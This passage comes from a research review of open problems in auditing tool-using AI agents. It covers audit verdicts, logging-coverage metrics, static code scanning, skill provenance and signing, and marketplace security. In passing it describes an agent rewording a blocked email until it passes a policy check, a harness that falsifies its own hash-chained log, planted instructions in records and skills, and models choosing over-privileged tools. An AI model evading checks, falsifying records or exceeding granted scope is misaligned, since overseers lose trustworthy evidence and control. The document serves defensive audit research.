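# Open research problems in auditing tool-using AI agents: detection, enforcement and recovery

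## What an audit of an agent must establish

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and chooses which tools to call, so it can act outside the conversation by, for example, sending emails, changing databases or handing work to other agents. An auditor must establish afterwards what the agent did, whether that broke a rule, who was responsible, and whether the records supporting these answers can be trusted. The position paper *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) divides this task into five parts and lists six research problems that hinder it.

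### One email

In their running example, a firm's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. The firm wants to know what happened, whether the agent followed policy, and who or what was responsible.

Several components are involved between the employee's request and the sent email. The model only produces text. When that text contains a tool call, meaning a request to a program or service with its arguments (here a recipient, a subject line and a body), other software, called the harness, has to run it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) uses "harness" for all code that executes between model calls. This code parses the call, runs it, formats the result and assembles the next prompt. It usually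 writes the log as well. The ability to send email may have come from a skill, a package of instructions and code that the agent loaded while it worked and that a third party may have written. The agent may also have passed the drafting and some of the customer data to a second agent with its own context. The disclosure could have started, or evidence of it could have been lost, at any of these points.

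### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues treat accountability as the goal, meaning that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility for violations. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. Auditing means reconstructing behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. In the email case, auditing starts when the complaint arrives, but the firm determined how auditable the system would be much earlier, when it decided what the harness would log. The paper's central claim is therefore that no agent system can be accountable without auditability.

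Other writers define accountability more broadly. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, uses public-administration scholar Mark Bovens's definition, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can question it and pass judgement, with consequences to follow. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) reviews the literature and describes an information phase, a debate, and a judgement that may carry sanctions. Nian and colleagues cover the information phase and part of the judgement, but not who may demand an account from the firm or what happens to the firm afterwards. A company could therefore keep excellent records without having to answer to anyone.

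Their central claim also fits the tradition of estate auditing better than that of public defence. Cranefield and Oren recount how estate auditors checked a steward's accounts against clear standards, while officials in ancient Athens defended their conduct before a public assembly. An assembly can judge a speech without records, but an auditor needs them to determine whether a particular email broke a particular rule.

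Monitoring is separate from auditing, though it may use the same data. A monitor watches a run in progress so that someone can step in. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines auditability as the principle that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, and it treats monitoring as one use that deployers make of audit data. Observability tools display the events of a run in detail, but they don't amount to an audit either. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) point out in *LEDGER* that reviewers still have to work out which actions and checks matter for a given conclusion. For example, a dashboard entry showing a successful call to the mail service may be enough for an operator, but an auditor needs the body of the email and the name of whoever approved it.

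### The five parts of a verdict

Nian and colleagues write the outcome of a defensible audit as

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

where $s$ is the action under audit, $c$ the context in which it happened, $\nu$ the finding that it complied with or violated a stated policy, $r$ the responsible component or chain of components, and $\sigma$ the guarantee that protects the supporting record against alteration. For each part they define one measure of whether the evidence exists and another of how usable it is.

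For the action, the *action coverage rate* is the share of policy-relevant steps that appear in the record at all:

$$\mathrm{ACR} = \frac{|\{s_i \in S_{rel} : \hat F(s_i) \neq \emptyset\}|}{|S_{rel}|}$$

Here $S_{rel}$ is the set of policy-relevant steps the agent actually took, and $\hat F(s_i)$ is the set of fields about step $s_i$ that an auditor can recover from the record. *Record fidelity* is the share of necessary fields that an auditor can recover, averaged over the steps that appear in the record. A log that records only "email sent" for each email scores 1 on coverage and close to 0 on fidelity.

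An auditor needs context because the same email can look innocent or suspicious depending on what came before it. Suppose a policy check blocked a first draft, the agent reworded it, and the employee approved the second version. An auditor who has only the customer query and the sent email cannot tell whether the agent ran without being blocked or retried until it got around the check. If the record shows no approval, the auditor also cannot tell whether nobody approved the email or the harness did not log the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase of a run, and leave the measurement problem open.

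Responsibility rarely sits with a single component. The chain may run from the mail service back through a tool, a skill and two agents to the employee, and an action counts as fully attributed only if the auditor can follow the chain all the way. For integrity the paper offers a scale with four levels:

- no protection;
- an append-only log, from which nobody can delete entries;
- a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so that an edit breaks the later links;
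- digital signatures, which an outsider can verify.

The rest of the verdict depends on integrity, since a finding of compliance is worth little if someone may have rewritten the log.

### Complied, violated, undecidable

A policy check can find compliance or a violation, or it can be undecidable because the record lacks information that the rule requires. This use of "undecidable" is unrelated to undecidability in the theory of computation. Let $F_\pi$ be the set of fields that a rule $\pi$ requires. Nian and colleagues prove that if one of those fields is absent from every recorded step that could bear on the rule, then $\pi$ is undecidable, however many events the log contains. For example, suppose a rule allows customer data to leave a firm only with prior approval. If the firm's harness never logs approvals, an auditor cannot determine from the log whether the agent followed the rule,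 even if the log has a million entries.

The proposition is stricter than some rules need. Suppose a rule requires an email to go to an address on an approved list and to have a manager's approval, and the approval field is missing from the record. If the recorded address is not on the list, the email broke the rule whether or not a manager approved it. Under the proposition, the case is still undecidable because a required field is missing. An auditor who followed the proposition strictly would therefore sometimes withhold a finding that the evidence supports.

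The paper also covers only structural rules, which a program can check from recorded fields. Semantic rules depend on what content means, and the paper's example is a ban on disclosing information that could identify a customer. This limit matters in the email case because the complaint is about a disclosure. With a perfect record, an auditor could establish that the employee approved the email before it went out, but would still have no mechanical way to decide whether its text gave away too much.

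*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026), a later work from the same group, extends the three answers from single actions to claims about many actions, such as "a person approves every external email". Such a claim can be supported, contradicted or undecidable. One authenticated external email without approval contradicts the example claim, provided that the log of approvals is complete for the period. Supporting it takes far more evidence, which must show that the records captured every external email in the period and that a person approved each one.

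A constructed example from Zhao and colleagues shows why an audit needs "undecidable" as a distinct verdict. The agent's log lists no approval for an email, and the firm lost the approval server's log for that hour in a storage migration. Reporting a violation would be a mistake, because the approval may have existed even though no surviving record shows it. Zhao and colleagues would have the auditor return "undecidable", name the record that would have settled the matter, and report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

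### Before, during and after the run

Nian and colleagues sort the mechanisms by when they operate. Detection means inspecting the agent before deployment. A scan of the firm's code, configuration and skills might find that the email skill writes no structured log entry or is not pinned to a known version, or that the customer query has no place for an approval step. Their scanner, Agent Audit, looks for related security faults. Scans like these can reveal likely gaps, but they cannot establish what the agent will do on a given day or what its log will contain.

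Enforcement happens during the run. A mediation layer, such as the program Aegis, sits between the agent and its tools, checks each call before it runs and records the decision. In the email case, the layer could have held the email, compared it with the data-handling policy, asked the employee for approval and signed a record of the outcome. No other stage lets anyone observe a live action and create protected evidence of it at the same moment. However, the layer covers only what happens inside the runtime, and it records the immediate caller more reliably than the people and agents further up the chain.

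Recovery works afterwards with whatever evidence has survived, and it can combine material from several systems. It cannot restore a field that nobody captured and that left no trace elsewhere. A signature added later protects the record only from then on, because the earlier entries may already have changed. Some reconstruction is possible even without logs. Implicit execution tracing, also from this group, hides a statistical signal in each agent's text so that an auditor can later infer which agent wrote which passage.

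Recovery in this sense means finding out what happened. It does not reverse the agent's actions, such as sending an email. Other work uses the word for undoing. Shah and Kathrotia include the rollback of files, memory and the model's cached state, and USC's *The Auditable AI Ecosystem* lists a separate tool that reverses a committed action when the information behind it no longer holds.

The paper correctly concludes that no single stage is enough, but the stages contribute unequally. In its assessment, enforcement directly supports every part of the verdict except responsibility, which it supports only partially. Detection gives only partial signals for all five parts. Recovery is limited by any gaps in the run's records, so a firm that neglects recording while the agent works will have little evidence to use afterwards.

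### The open problems

The table gives the six problems of Nian and colleagues, in the order of their three classes.

| Class | Problem | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Predicting gaps from code | Can static analysis tell before deployment which parts of the verdict the records will fail to support? |
| Detection | Provenance of skills | What is the least that a skill chosen during a run must carry for an auditor to trace responsibility? |
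| Enforcement | Full delegation chain | How can a mediation layer capture who asked whom, if frameworks share no common event format? |
| Enforcement | Semantic rules | Which rules about meaning can a program decide from the record, and how many extra fields does that take? |
| Recovery | Adversarial recovery | How well does attribution without logs hold up when an attacker targets the signal? |
| Recovery | Several parties | How can parties with partial records reach a joint verdict if none of them holds the whole? |

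Three further questions apply to all these classes. One is whether the log has been tampered with or leaves anything out. The integrity scale grades how well existing entries are protected, but a protected log can be false or incomplete from the start. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a harness made to omit or invent entries as it wrote its own hash-chained log, and the chain still verified every time.

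An audit must also establish whether the agent followed rules that apply across a long run. "No external email after the agent has read customer records, unless someone has removed the names" depends on the order of events, so an auditor needs the history of the run to apply it. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent logs through a monitor for such rules. The logs rarely contained approvals and never timestamps, so the monitor could do little more than flag risky kinds of action.

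Finally, when several agents are involved, an audit must establish whose mistake caused the outcome. A complete delegation chain shows only who asked whom. Shah and Kathrotia report that on Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from multi-agent systems, the best of the three methods first tried found the step responsible for the failure in only 14.2% of cases.

### How well the framework holds up

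Nian and colleagues call their five conditions jointly necessary. This follows from how they defined a verdict, which has five parts with one condition assigned to each. A verdict with six parts would have made six conditions necessary, so the important question is whether they chose the right parts. They argue that any sixth candidate either reduces to one of the five, as timeliness reduces to the delay before an auditor can detect a violation, or is a constraint on design, as privacy is. They acknowledge that they have no formal proof of completeness and that physical robots, or agents under real-time safety constraints, may require something more.

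An audit may also need to establish cause. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) draw on accident investigation in fields such as aviation. They look for causes in the system (its training data or standing instructions), in the context (a planted instruction in something the agent read) and in the agent's own errors of understanding or decision. To test these explanations, they call for system documentation and details of the tools as well as activity logs. Cause matters even if an audit only settles compliance and leaves prevention to others, because the verdict includes responsibility, which is hard to assign without knowing the cause. If hidden text in a customer record told the agent to include the data, a complete record of the chain from employee to mail service would still not identify whoever planted the text.

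The five-part verdict also has no place for information about the auditor. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, how far the auditor and agent share components such as the underlying model, and how strong an adversary the evidence withstands. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. Only the evidence grade has a counterpart in the five-part verdict, so the vendor and an outside examiner could submit identical verdicts on the email, and a reader could not tell which deserved more confidence. The auditor's independence is perhaps a property of the audit more than of the system, but Nian and colleagues set out to describe a *defensible* verdict, and defensibility depends in large part on independence.

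Completeness looks like the most serious gap. The denominator of the coverage rate is the number of relevant steps the agent actually took. A researcher with a full log of a test run knows that number, but an auditor in a dispute has only the record and so cannot calculate the rate, even though the framework exists for disputes. Ghanem and Al-Bander separate a record's integrity from its coverage and require a declaration of its scope alongside the grades. Zhao and colleagues have since made a similar change by requiring evidence of coverage, such as a second record that the agent does not write.

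The evidence for the framework is limited. It comes from three tools tested on open-source projects, curated attacks and small controlled groups of agents. The group that proposed the framework also built the tools, a fact the paper lists first among its limitations. The scan of public code counts security faults as a proxy for auditability. Nobody has yet measured all five parts on one deployed system and reached a verdict. The formal definition also leaves open when a system is auditable, because it consists of seven thresholds and the paper gives no guidance on their values. The firm under audit could therefore set its own pass mark unless a regulator or customer intervenes.

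Dai and colleagues, at universities in Singapore and the United States, provide some support for the diagnosis from outside the group. They examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. A language model made the judgements, citing a file and line for each, and a model from a second vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks. The human spot check did not cover this property. The result supports the claim that the gap exists but leaves open whether five-part verdicts would close it. Zhao and colleagues do not settle that question either, because they constructed their records without running an agent. They do describe a suitable test, which is to plant known violations in runs with complete reference records, delete fields or whole records, and count how often an auditor reaches the right verdict,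 including the verdict that the case is undecidable.

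## Detection: predicting from code what an agent will fail to record

Recovery cannot fill every gap in a record, so a firm would like to know about the gaps before it deploys the agent. The first open problem Nian and colleagues list is whether static analysis, which examines a program without running it, can predict those gaps from the code's structure, its logging statements and the format of its log entries. They want a prediction for all five parts of the verdict. They define four measures for the action and its context, the two parts that depend most directly on what the harness records.

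### What a scanner would have to predict

The first two measures are the action coverage rate (ACR) and record fidelity (RF). Policy-relevant steps include tool calls, database queries, approvals and hand-offs to other agents. If $S_{cov}$ is the set of those that left at least one field in the record, ACR is their share of all relevant steps, and

$$\mathrm{RF} = \frac{1}{|S_{cov}|}\sum_{s \in S_{cov}} \frac{|F_{obs}(s) \cap \hat F(s)|}{|F_{obs}(s)|}$$

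where $F_{obs}(s)$ is the smallest set of fields from which an auditor could reconstruct the outward effect of step $s$, and $\hat F(s)$ is the set of fields about it that the record preserves. If relevant steps occurred and none left a trace, RF is 0.

For context, Nian and colleagues divide the run into segments $I_1, \dots, I_q$, each an unbroken stretch of steps in the same phase. A segment counts as observed if an auditor can infer from the record both that it happened and which phase it was. *Lifecycle phase coverage* is the share of observed segments, and *gap burden* is the total size of the others, in steps or in time:

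$$\mathrm{LPC} = \frac{|\{I_\ell : I_\ell \text{ observed}\}|}{q}, \qquad \mathrm{GB} = \sum_{I_\ell \text{ not observed}} |I_\ell|$$

Suppose the email agent makes four tool calls: it queries the customer records, queries the outside service, requests approval and sends the email. An auditor needs the tool's name, the time, the arguments and the result of each call, but the harness logs only the name and the time. Every call appears in the log, so ACR is 4/4 = 1, while RF is 2/4 = 0.5. Suppose the agent also revised its draft twenty times before requesting approval, without calling a tool, and the harness logged none of these revisions. The run has four segments (retrieval, revision, approval and sending), and the auditor can identify all but revision from the tool names. LPC is therefore 3/4 and GB is 20 steps. If the agent had revised the draft only once, LPC would still be 3/4 but GB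 would be 1, which is why the framework uses both.

The auditor learns from this log that the agent requested approval and then sent an email, but not who received the email, what it contained or whether the employee agreed.

Published log formats permit records that omit a tool call's arguments. In the format of *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026), the record of a tool call includes the tool's name and an identifier, but a preview and a hash of the arguments are optional. The hash only lets an auditor confirm a guess at the arguments. In their work on auditable claims, Zhao and colleagues point out a similar gap in a draft internet standard for agent authorisation. Its seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but not the arguments that determine the action's effect, such as the recipient.

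All four measures describe a single run, so a scanner has to predict them from code that covers every run the system could make. It could probably predict fidelity for a given call quite well, because the logging statement fixes which fields the harness writes. Coverage also depends on the path the run takes. If the harness writes its log entry after the mail service replies, and the service fails, the program may jump to its error handler and skip the entry. Gap burden is probably the hardest to predict, because the same loop may run once or a thousand times.

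### How Agent Audit reads code

*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes the tool that Nian and colleagues used for their evidence. The tool looks for security faults, not recording gaps, but it shows what static analysis of an agent involves. It runs four scanners in parallel on different kinds of file, and a rule engine merges duplicate findings and gives each finding a confidence score.

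The code scanner follows untrusted data through a function, a method called taint analysis:

1. It recognises functions that an agent can call as tools, using twelve patterns such as the `@tool` label that some frameworks place above them.
2. It marks function parameters and model output as untrusted.
3. It builds a graph of how values pass from one variable to another.
4. It checks for safeguards along the way, such as code that escapes text before a shell receives it.
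5. It searches the graph for a path from untrusted data to a dangerous operation, such as running a shell command or a database query.

The scanner assigns a starting confidence of 0.90 to a finding inside a tool function and 0.55 to one in an ordinary function. A safeguard multiplies the score by 0.20, so the tool finding would fall to 0.18. The scanner suppresses findings below 0.30 as likely false positives.

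A separate scanner in Agent Audit parses the configuration files of tool servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). It checks for faults such as overly broad file access, servers from unverified sources, missing authentication and tool descriptions with planted instructions. General-purpose scanners treat these configuration files as opaque data. Agent Audit also looks for exposed credentials by matching text against more than forty patterns for keys and passwords. It discards matches with too little randomness to be real secrets and lowers the score of matches in test and example files. The last scanner looks for excessive operating-system privileges.

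Zhang and colleagues tested the tool on 22 samples in which experts had annotated 42 vulnerabilities. It found 40 and raised six false alarms. Among general-purpose scanners, Semgrep found 10 and Bandit found 11, both with no false alarms. But Zhang and colleagues built the benchmark themselves, and ten of the 42 vulnerabilities are configuration faults that Semgrep does not cover, so the result mostly shows that rules written for agents can find the faults specific to them.

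Taint analysis could in principle predict recording gaps. The scanner would look for paths from a tool's arguments to a log entry instead of to a shell. One path from untrusted input to a shell is enough for a security finding, but full coverage requires a log entry on every path through the call, including the error paths. Agent Audit cannot currently check this because it does not follow data from one function into another, and a harness may well write its log in shared code outside the tool. Agent Audit also analyses only Python in depth. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) presents MCP-BiFlow, an analyser for tool servers that follows data across functions, both into a tool and back out of it. It looks for unsafe data flows, but a scanner for recording gaps would need to trace data in the same way.

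### What 617 security findings measure

Nian and colleagues use an Agent Audit report on six open-source projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. The scan produced 617 findings. Agent Audit rated 269 of them (44%) as critical and put 134 in its highest confidence tier. Tool misuse, in which a tool function accepts input from the model without validating it, made up 64% of the findings.

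Nian and colleagues call this a lower bound, reasoning that public code with basic security gaps is unlikely to meet the harder demands of an audit. But their scan of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, suggests that raw counts can overstate the number of real faults. A later version of the tool produced 680 findings and automatically classified 615 of them (90.4%) as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions wide privileges. Triage confirmed 31 of the other 65 and left 34 for manual review. Of these 65, 58 concerned exposed credentials and seven concerned unsafe code execution, including a command in a skill definition. The six projects differ from OpenClaw, and their false-positive rate may be much lower. Nian and colleagues don't report that rate, however, so the number of real faults could be well below the 617 findings.

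Even an error-free count would only be a proxy for gaps in the record. Nian and colleagues argue that a system with unvalidated tool inputs cannot produce trustworthy action records. Their argument is most convincing for integrity, since an attacker who can run commands through a tool may also be able to rewrite a log on the same machine. It is much less convincing for coverage and fidelity, because a tool can log every command in full even if it passes the model's text straight to a shell, and a mail tool can validate all its inputs and still log nothing.

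The units also differ. A scan counts places in the code, so larger projects have higher counts. ACR and RF are shares of what happened or survived in a run. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their findings don't directly measure auditability, and nobody appears to have tested whether scan counts correlate with ACR or RF.

### CatchBench and the value of flagging everything

An audit method may score badly because the record contains too little information or because the method is too weak, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests methods on three views of an agent: its declared configuration before a run, the growing log during a run, and the finished log. The benchmark contains 1,187 configurations and 1,162 recorded runs. A method has to predict from part of a log whether the run will fail. When given the finished log,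 it has to detect the failure or find the step that caused it. The best of eleven language models on the main board found that step in 45% of 126 failed runs.

Only the configuration test corresponds to detection before deployment. A method has to flag each excess capability, meaning one that is declared but that the agent's task does not need. Its score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged capabilities that are excess) and recall (the share of excess capabilities that it flags). Across all sources, 43% of declared capabilities are excess, so a method that flags everything without examining it has a precision of 0.430, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.601. A combination of five rules reaches a precision of 0.511, a recall of 0.910 and an F1 of 0.654, a gain in F1 of only 0.053 (95% interval 0.030 to 0.077).

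The pooled figure also hides large differences between sources:

| Source of configurations | F1, flag everything | F1, combined rules |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 0.388 | 0.448 |
| n8n | 0.154 | 0.411 |
| MCP servers | 0.654 | 0.644 |
| InjecAgent | 0.750 | 0.961 |
| SWE-agent | 0.574 | 0.570 |
| Synthetic | 0.763 | 0.842 |
| All sources | 0.601 | 0.654 |

The high score on InjecAgent reflects how its compilers built the data. Each configuration lists the needed tool first, so a rule that keeps the first entry and flags the rest gets a perfect score without using names or permissions. SWE-agent is the most relevant source here because its labels come from actual runs. A capability counts as excess if the agent declared it but did not use it in the paired run. The rules did no better on SWE-agent than flagging everything. The labels are rough, however, since an agent may need a tool in one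 run that it left unused in another.

CatchBench scores excess permissions, not missing log entries, so these numbers don't carry over to recording, but its checks against misleading results do. One check compares predictors with models that use only run size. On finished runs from SWE-Gym, a collection of software-engineering tasks, information about how steps depend on each other appeared to improve failure detection. It raised ROC-AUC, a ranking score on which 0.5 is chance, by 0.147 over a simple linear model of run size. Against a more flexible model of run size, the difference was −0.005. If larger projects have more recording gaps, a predictor of those gaps could likewise score well just by tracking project size.

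### Work on the instrumentation itself

Some work from 2026 examines logging directly, mostly by running systems. Zhao and colleagues' AgentTelemetry benchmark injects fourteen types of fault and compares which of them each of five logging set-ups can expose. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) uses AgentTelemetry's logging code for a more specific test. An agent pipeline has to update one record, and the test plants a reference that is valid but wrong for the task, such as one to the wrong version, in one of nine components. The 216 faulty runs form pairs with the same symptom and outcome but different origins, so an auditor can tell the two runs in a pair apart only if the log preserves evidence of where the wrong reference entered. Both benchmarks test what a given logging set-up supports, without trying to predict from code what it will record.

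An auditor can count logging statements without running the code. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey, reports that Foalem and colleagues counted them in 110 open-source machine-learning applications and found the most in training code and the fewest in deployment code. This may mean that deployment is recorded less fully, but the number of statements is a poor guide to coverage, since a single statement in a harness can record every tool call. Many statements in separate tools can still omit the arguments.

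A language model can also check source code for recording properties, as in the audit of sixteen frameworks by Dai and colleagues. On a sample covering the properties besides the main one, human annotators agreed with the model in 26 of 33 cases, one case too few to meet the 80% threshold set in advance. Dai and colleagues based no claims on those properties.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have predicted the four measures from code and then compared the predictions with runs of the same code. To do so, researchers would first fix the version of each system, the kinds of action that count as relevant, the fields each kind needs and the names of the phases. They would have to do this before looking at any logs, or they could fit the definitions to what the logs contain. They would then register the scanner's predictions and run the systems. The tasks should include failed calls,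 retries, refused approvals and hand-offs, because successful runs may never reach the code where a log entry is missing. Injecting faults where the harness calls a tool would trigger some of these events.

To measure the true values, the researchers need a reference record that the harness does not write. *ExecWeave* (2026) explains that if a tool contains no tracing code, the application's trace cannot independently establish that an action took effect. Monitoring in the operating system can record the effect, but may not be able to link it to the request that caused it. The reference record would therefore have to combine application traces with operating-system monitoring.

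The harness should also log a call's arguments at the point where the call runs. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examines calls that change between the model's request and execution, for instance because of how the system passes quotation marks or backslashes to a program. Its Windows data contain 47,828 shell calls by coding agents, of which 11,982 had a form that exposed them to such changes. If the harness logs the requested arguments instead, researchers who compare the log with the model's request will find a perfect match even when the program received something else.

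Some of the tools needed for this already exist. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) combines static analysis of tool servers with an optional sandbox check. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and Singer, 2026) runs tools in a controlled environment and reports which data reach the text given to the model, alongside the capabilities each server declares. Both systems examine permissions and data flows rather than logs. Dai and colleagues have the closest design for logs. They ran five of their sixteen frameworks at the audited versions and compared the records with an outside ledger. However, their code audit assessed whether an outsider could check the record, so it produced no predicted values to compare with the ledger.

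The predictions would have to beat simple alternatives, such as assigning each system the average of the others or estimating gaps from the size of its code. Researchers should also test on frameworks not used to build the scanner, because a tool tuned to one framework's logging function could score well on every project that uses that framework. When a prediction fails, they could recalculate it using the paths the run actually took. If the new prediction is accurate, the error was in the scanner's estimate of how often each path would run; otherwise, it was in the scanner's analysis of the logging code.

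A test run with a reference record measures gaps directly, so it is probably better than static analysis for common paths. Static analysis would be most useful for rare paths that tests seldom reach, and the experiment should score those separately. The task becomes easier if a mediation layer handles all tool calls and logs every field, because the scanner then only has to find tools that bypass the layer. Finding those tools looks like the most tractable part of the problem, although this approach would still miss phases in which the agent calls no tool, such as the twenty revisions of the email.

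## Detection: what a skill must carry so its actions can be traced

A scan before deployment covers only the code the firm has at that point. If the agent can load skills while it works, it may later follow instructions that nobody at the firm has read. Nian and colleagues' second open problem is what such a skill must carry at a minimum. They suggest a signature, a version, a permission scope and an Auditability Card, their six-question form for disclosing what a system records, but they don't say which of these an auditor could do without.

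### How a skill enters a run

A skill is usually a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, often with scripts and reference documents beside it. According to *VCE-Skill* (2026), the agent at first sees only each skill's name and description. When it chooses a skill, it loads the instructions in SKILL.md into its context and opens the other files as the task requires. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) notes that the name and description help determine whether the agent chooses the skill, so a publisher can influence the choice with text alone. The instructions may then direct the agent to run the bundled scripts or call other tools. The agent does this with its own privileges, according to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026). In the email case, the mail service would receive an ordinary request from the firm's agent, with nothing to show that a third party's skill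 had prompted it.

Outside tools arrive in a similar way. A tool server gives the agent a schema for each tool, listing its name, purpose and arguments. The server's operator can change the code behind a tool without changing its schema.

An agent may load a different version of a skill from the one the firm reviewed. GitHub's *gh skill install* command fetches skills from repositories. According to its manual, a request that doesn't specify a version gets the latest tagged release or, if there is none, the current contents of the default branch. An agent may also rewrite its own skills. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) describes Memento-Skills, which edits a skill's instructions or code after a failure, and AutoSkill, which adds, merges or discards skills in response to user feedback. After such a change, the only copy of the instructions the agent followed may be on the firm's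 own machine.

A skill's behaviour can change even while the skill stays the same. If an outside service changes its data format, the skill's instructions may have effects their author never intended. *SoK* (2026), a review of work on agent skills, calls this environmental drift.

### What the supply-chain methods prove

Software developers already have several ways to trace a program to its origin. The simplest is to pin a version by the hash of its files. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved files with that hash. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes three systems that build on signatures. Sigstore ties short-lived keys to people's existing identities and records the signatures in a public log. With in-toto, a recipient can use signed statements to check that the files came from the expected production steps. SLSA uses the in-toto statement format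 to record how a build produced a file.

| Method | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned hash | The files are the same as when the firm fixed the hash | Who wrote them, and whether anyone reviewed them |
| Signature | The holder of a key approved these exact files | What the files do, and whether someone stole the key |
| Sigstore | A known identity signed the files, and a public log lists the signature | Whether the agent ever loaded them |
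| in-toto | The expected people or services vouched for each step | Whether a review among those steps was any good |
| SLSA | A build service produced the file from a stated source | Whether the source was safe |

Build attestations probably add less for skills than for compiled programs, because a skill's instructions and scripts often need no build. They may be more useful for recording that a scan and a human review took place before publication.

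NVIDIA signs the skills it publishes. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* explains that the signature covers the whole directory, so strict verification should fail if someone adds a script after signing. It also warns that signing does not prove a skill is safe. The auditor would learn from a valid signature who had released the mail skill, but the signature would still verify if the released skill contained an instruction to attach a customer's full history.

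The installer that GitHub (2026) announced in April writes a skill's repository, version and directory hash into SKILL.md, so every copy of the skill includes its provenance. The provenance is ordinary text, so anyone who can edit the skill's instructions can edit it too. The installer also seems to conflict with NVIDIA's scheme, because it changes SKILL.md, which the signature covers. NVIDIA recommends verifying the final installed directory, and that check would presumably fail.

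A publisher can also sign a list of the capabilities a skill may use, as *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) proposes. If the runtime blocks everything else, an insider who wants the skill to leak data has to declare the necessary capability under their own signature. The signed declaration would be strong evidence in a later audit.

### What marketplaces require

NVIDIA calls a skill verified only if it has been scanned, evaluated and signed and has a written description of its risks. Open marketplaces require much less. According to *Publishing*, OpenClaw's guide to the ClawHub marketplace, publishers need an account token that is valid for the named owner. ClawHub then validates the metadata and files and starts automated security checks. Plugin publishers can tie releases to a particular GitHub repository and workflow, but the steps for publishing a skill include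 no author signature. GitHub warns users that it does not verify the skills its command installs.

An account name may not show an auditor who published a skill. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes an early 2026 campaign in which twelve ClawHub accounts published at least 1,184 malicious skills, 677 of them from a single account. At the time, a publisher needed only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old. No marketplace linked skills to verified identities, so a victim could have traced a stolen password to one of the accounts without learning who was behind it.

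Most measurements of marketplaces concern harmful content. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that the marketplaces' own scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. The paper notes that high shares could reflect many malicious skills or many false positives, and the spread suggests that the results depend heavily on the scanner. These figures do not measure how many skills an auditor could trace. *After the Party* (2026) is more relevant to tracing because it examines the owner, source, version and review-status fields that ClawHub displays, but it cautions that a field's presence does not show that anyone inspected the skill.

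### Whether agents keep to a skill's scope

A record of which skill an agent loaded does not show that the agent kept to it. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on email, online shopping and file management. The benchmark has 60 skills and 174 tools, each with a privilege level from 0 (observation only) to 4 (bulk or administrative control). The models see ordinary descriptions but not the levels. Many requests have both a narrow solution and a broader one that needs fewer arguments.

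In 600 skill-selection queries, the model must choose the least privileged skill that can do the job. In another 1,543 queries, it receives a skill, the skill's full document and every tool in the domain, and must choose the smallest set of low-privilege tools that stays within the skill. Li and colleagues count a failure when the choice is over-privileged or the model gives no usable answer.

| Failure rate | Skill selection | Tool selection |
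|---|---|---|
| Best model | 35.5% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 45.2% (Qwen 3.6-Max) |
| Worst model | 52.7% (GPT-5.4) | 66.6% (GPT-5.4) |
| Clear requests, range over models | 3.3–16.7% | 4.5–50.9% |
| Ambiguous scope | 75.3–87.3% | not tested |
| Broader tool more convenient | not tested | 75.0–97.8% |
| Request near the skill's limit | not tested | 71.1–96.0% |

The tool-selection figures probably overstate how often models choose excess privileges. Li and colleagues count a choice as over-privileged if it includes any tool outside the reference set, whatever that tool's privilege level, so an unnecessary but harmless read counts. GPT-5.4 has the highest failure rate but the lowest over-privilege rate (43.8%), because its failures also include the 22.8% of its answers that were empty or unreadable. By subtraction, 17% to 29% of the tool-selection answers had too few privileges, but Li and colleagues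 leave these out of their failure rate when they conclude that models almost never fail by being too cautious.

USC estimates that models would get both stages exactly right for 6.4% to 14.3% of requests. It calculates this range by multiplying the exact-match rates of the two tasks, without running both stages on the same request. It also notes that the benchmark does not execute the chosen tools.

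An auditor cannot assume that an agent stayed within a skill's scope because the skill's document told it to. If a mail skill allowed only drafting and the agent sent the email anyway, responsibility shifts from the skill's publisher towards the agent and the firm that gave it the sending tool. To show that the agent exceeded the skill's scope, the auditor needs both a record of what the skill permitted and a log of the actual call.

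### Tracing a skill's text to its sources

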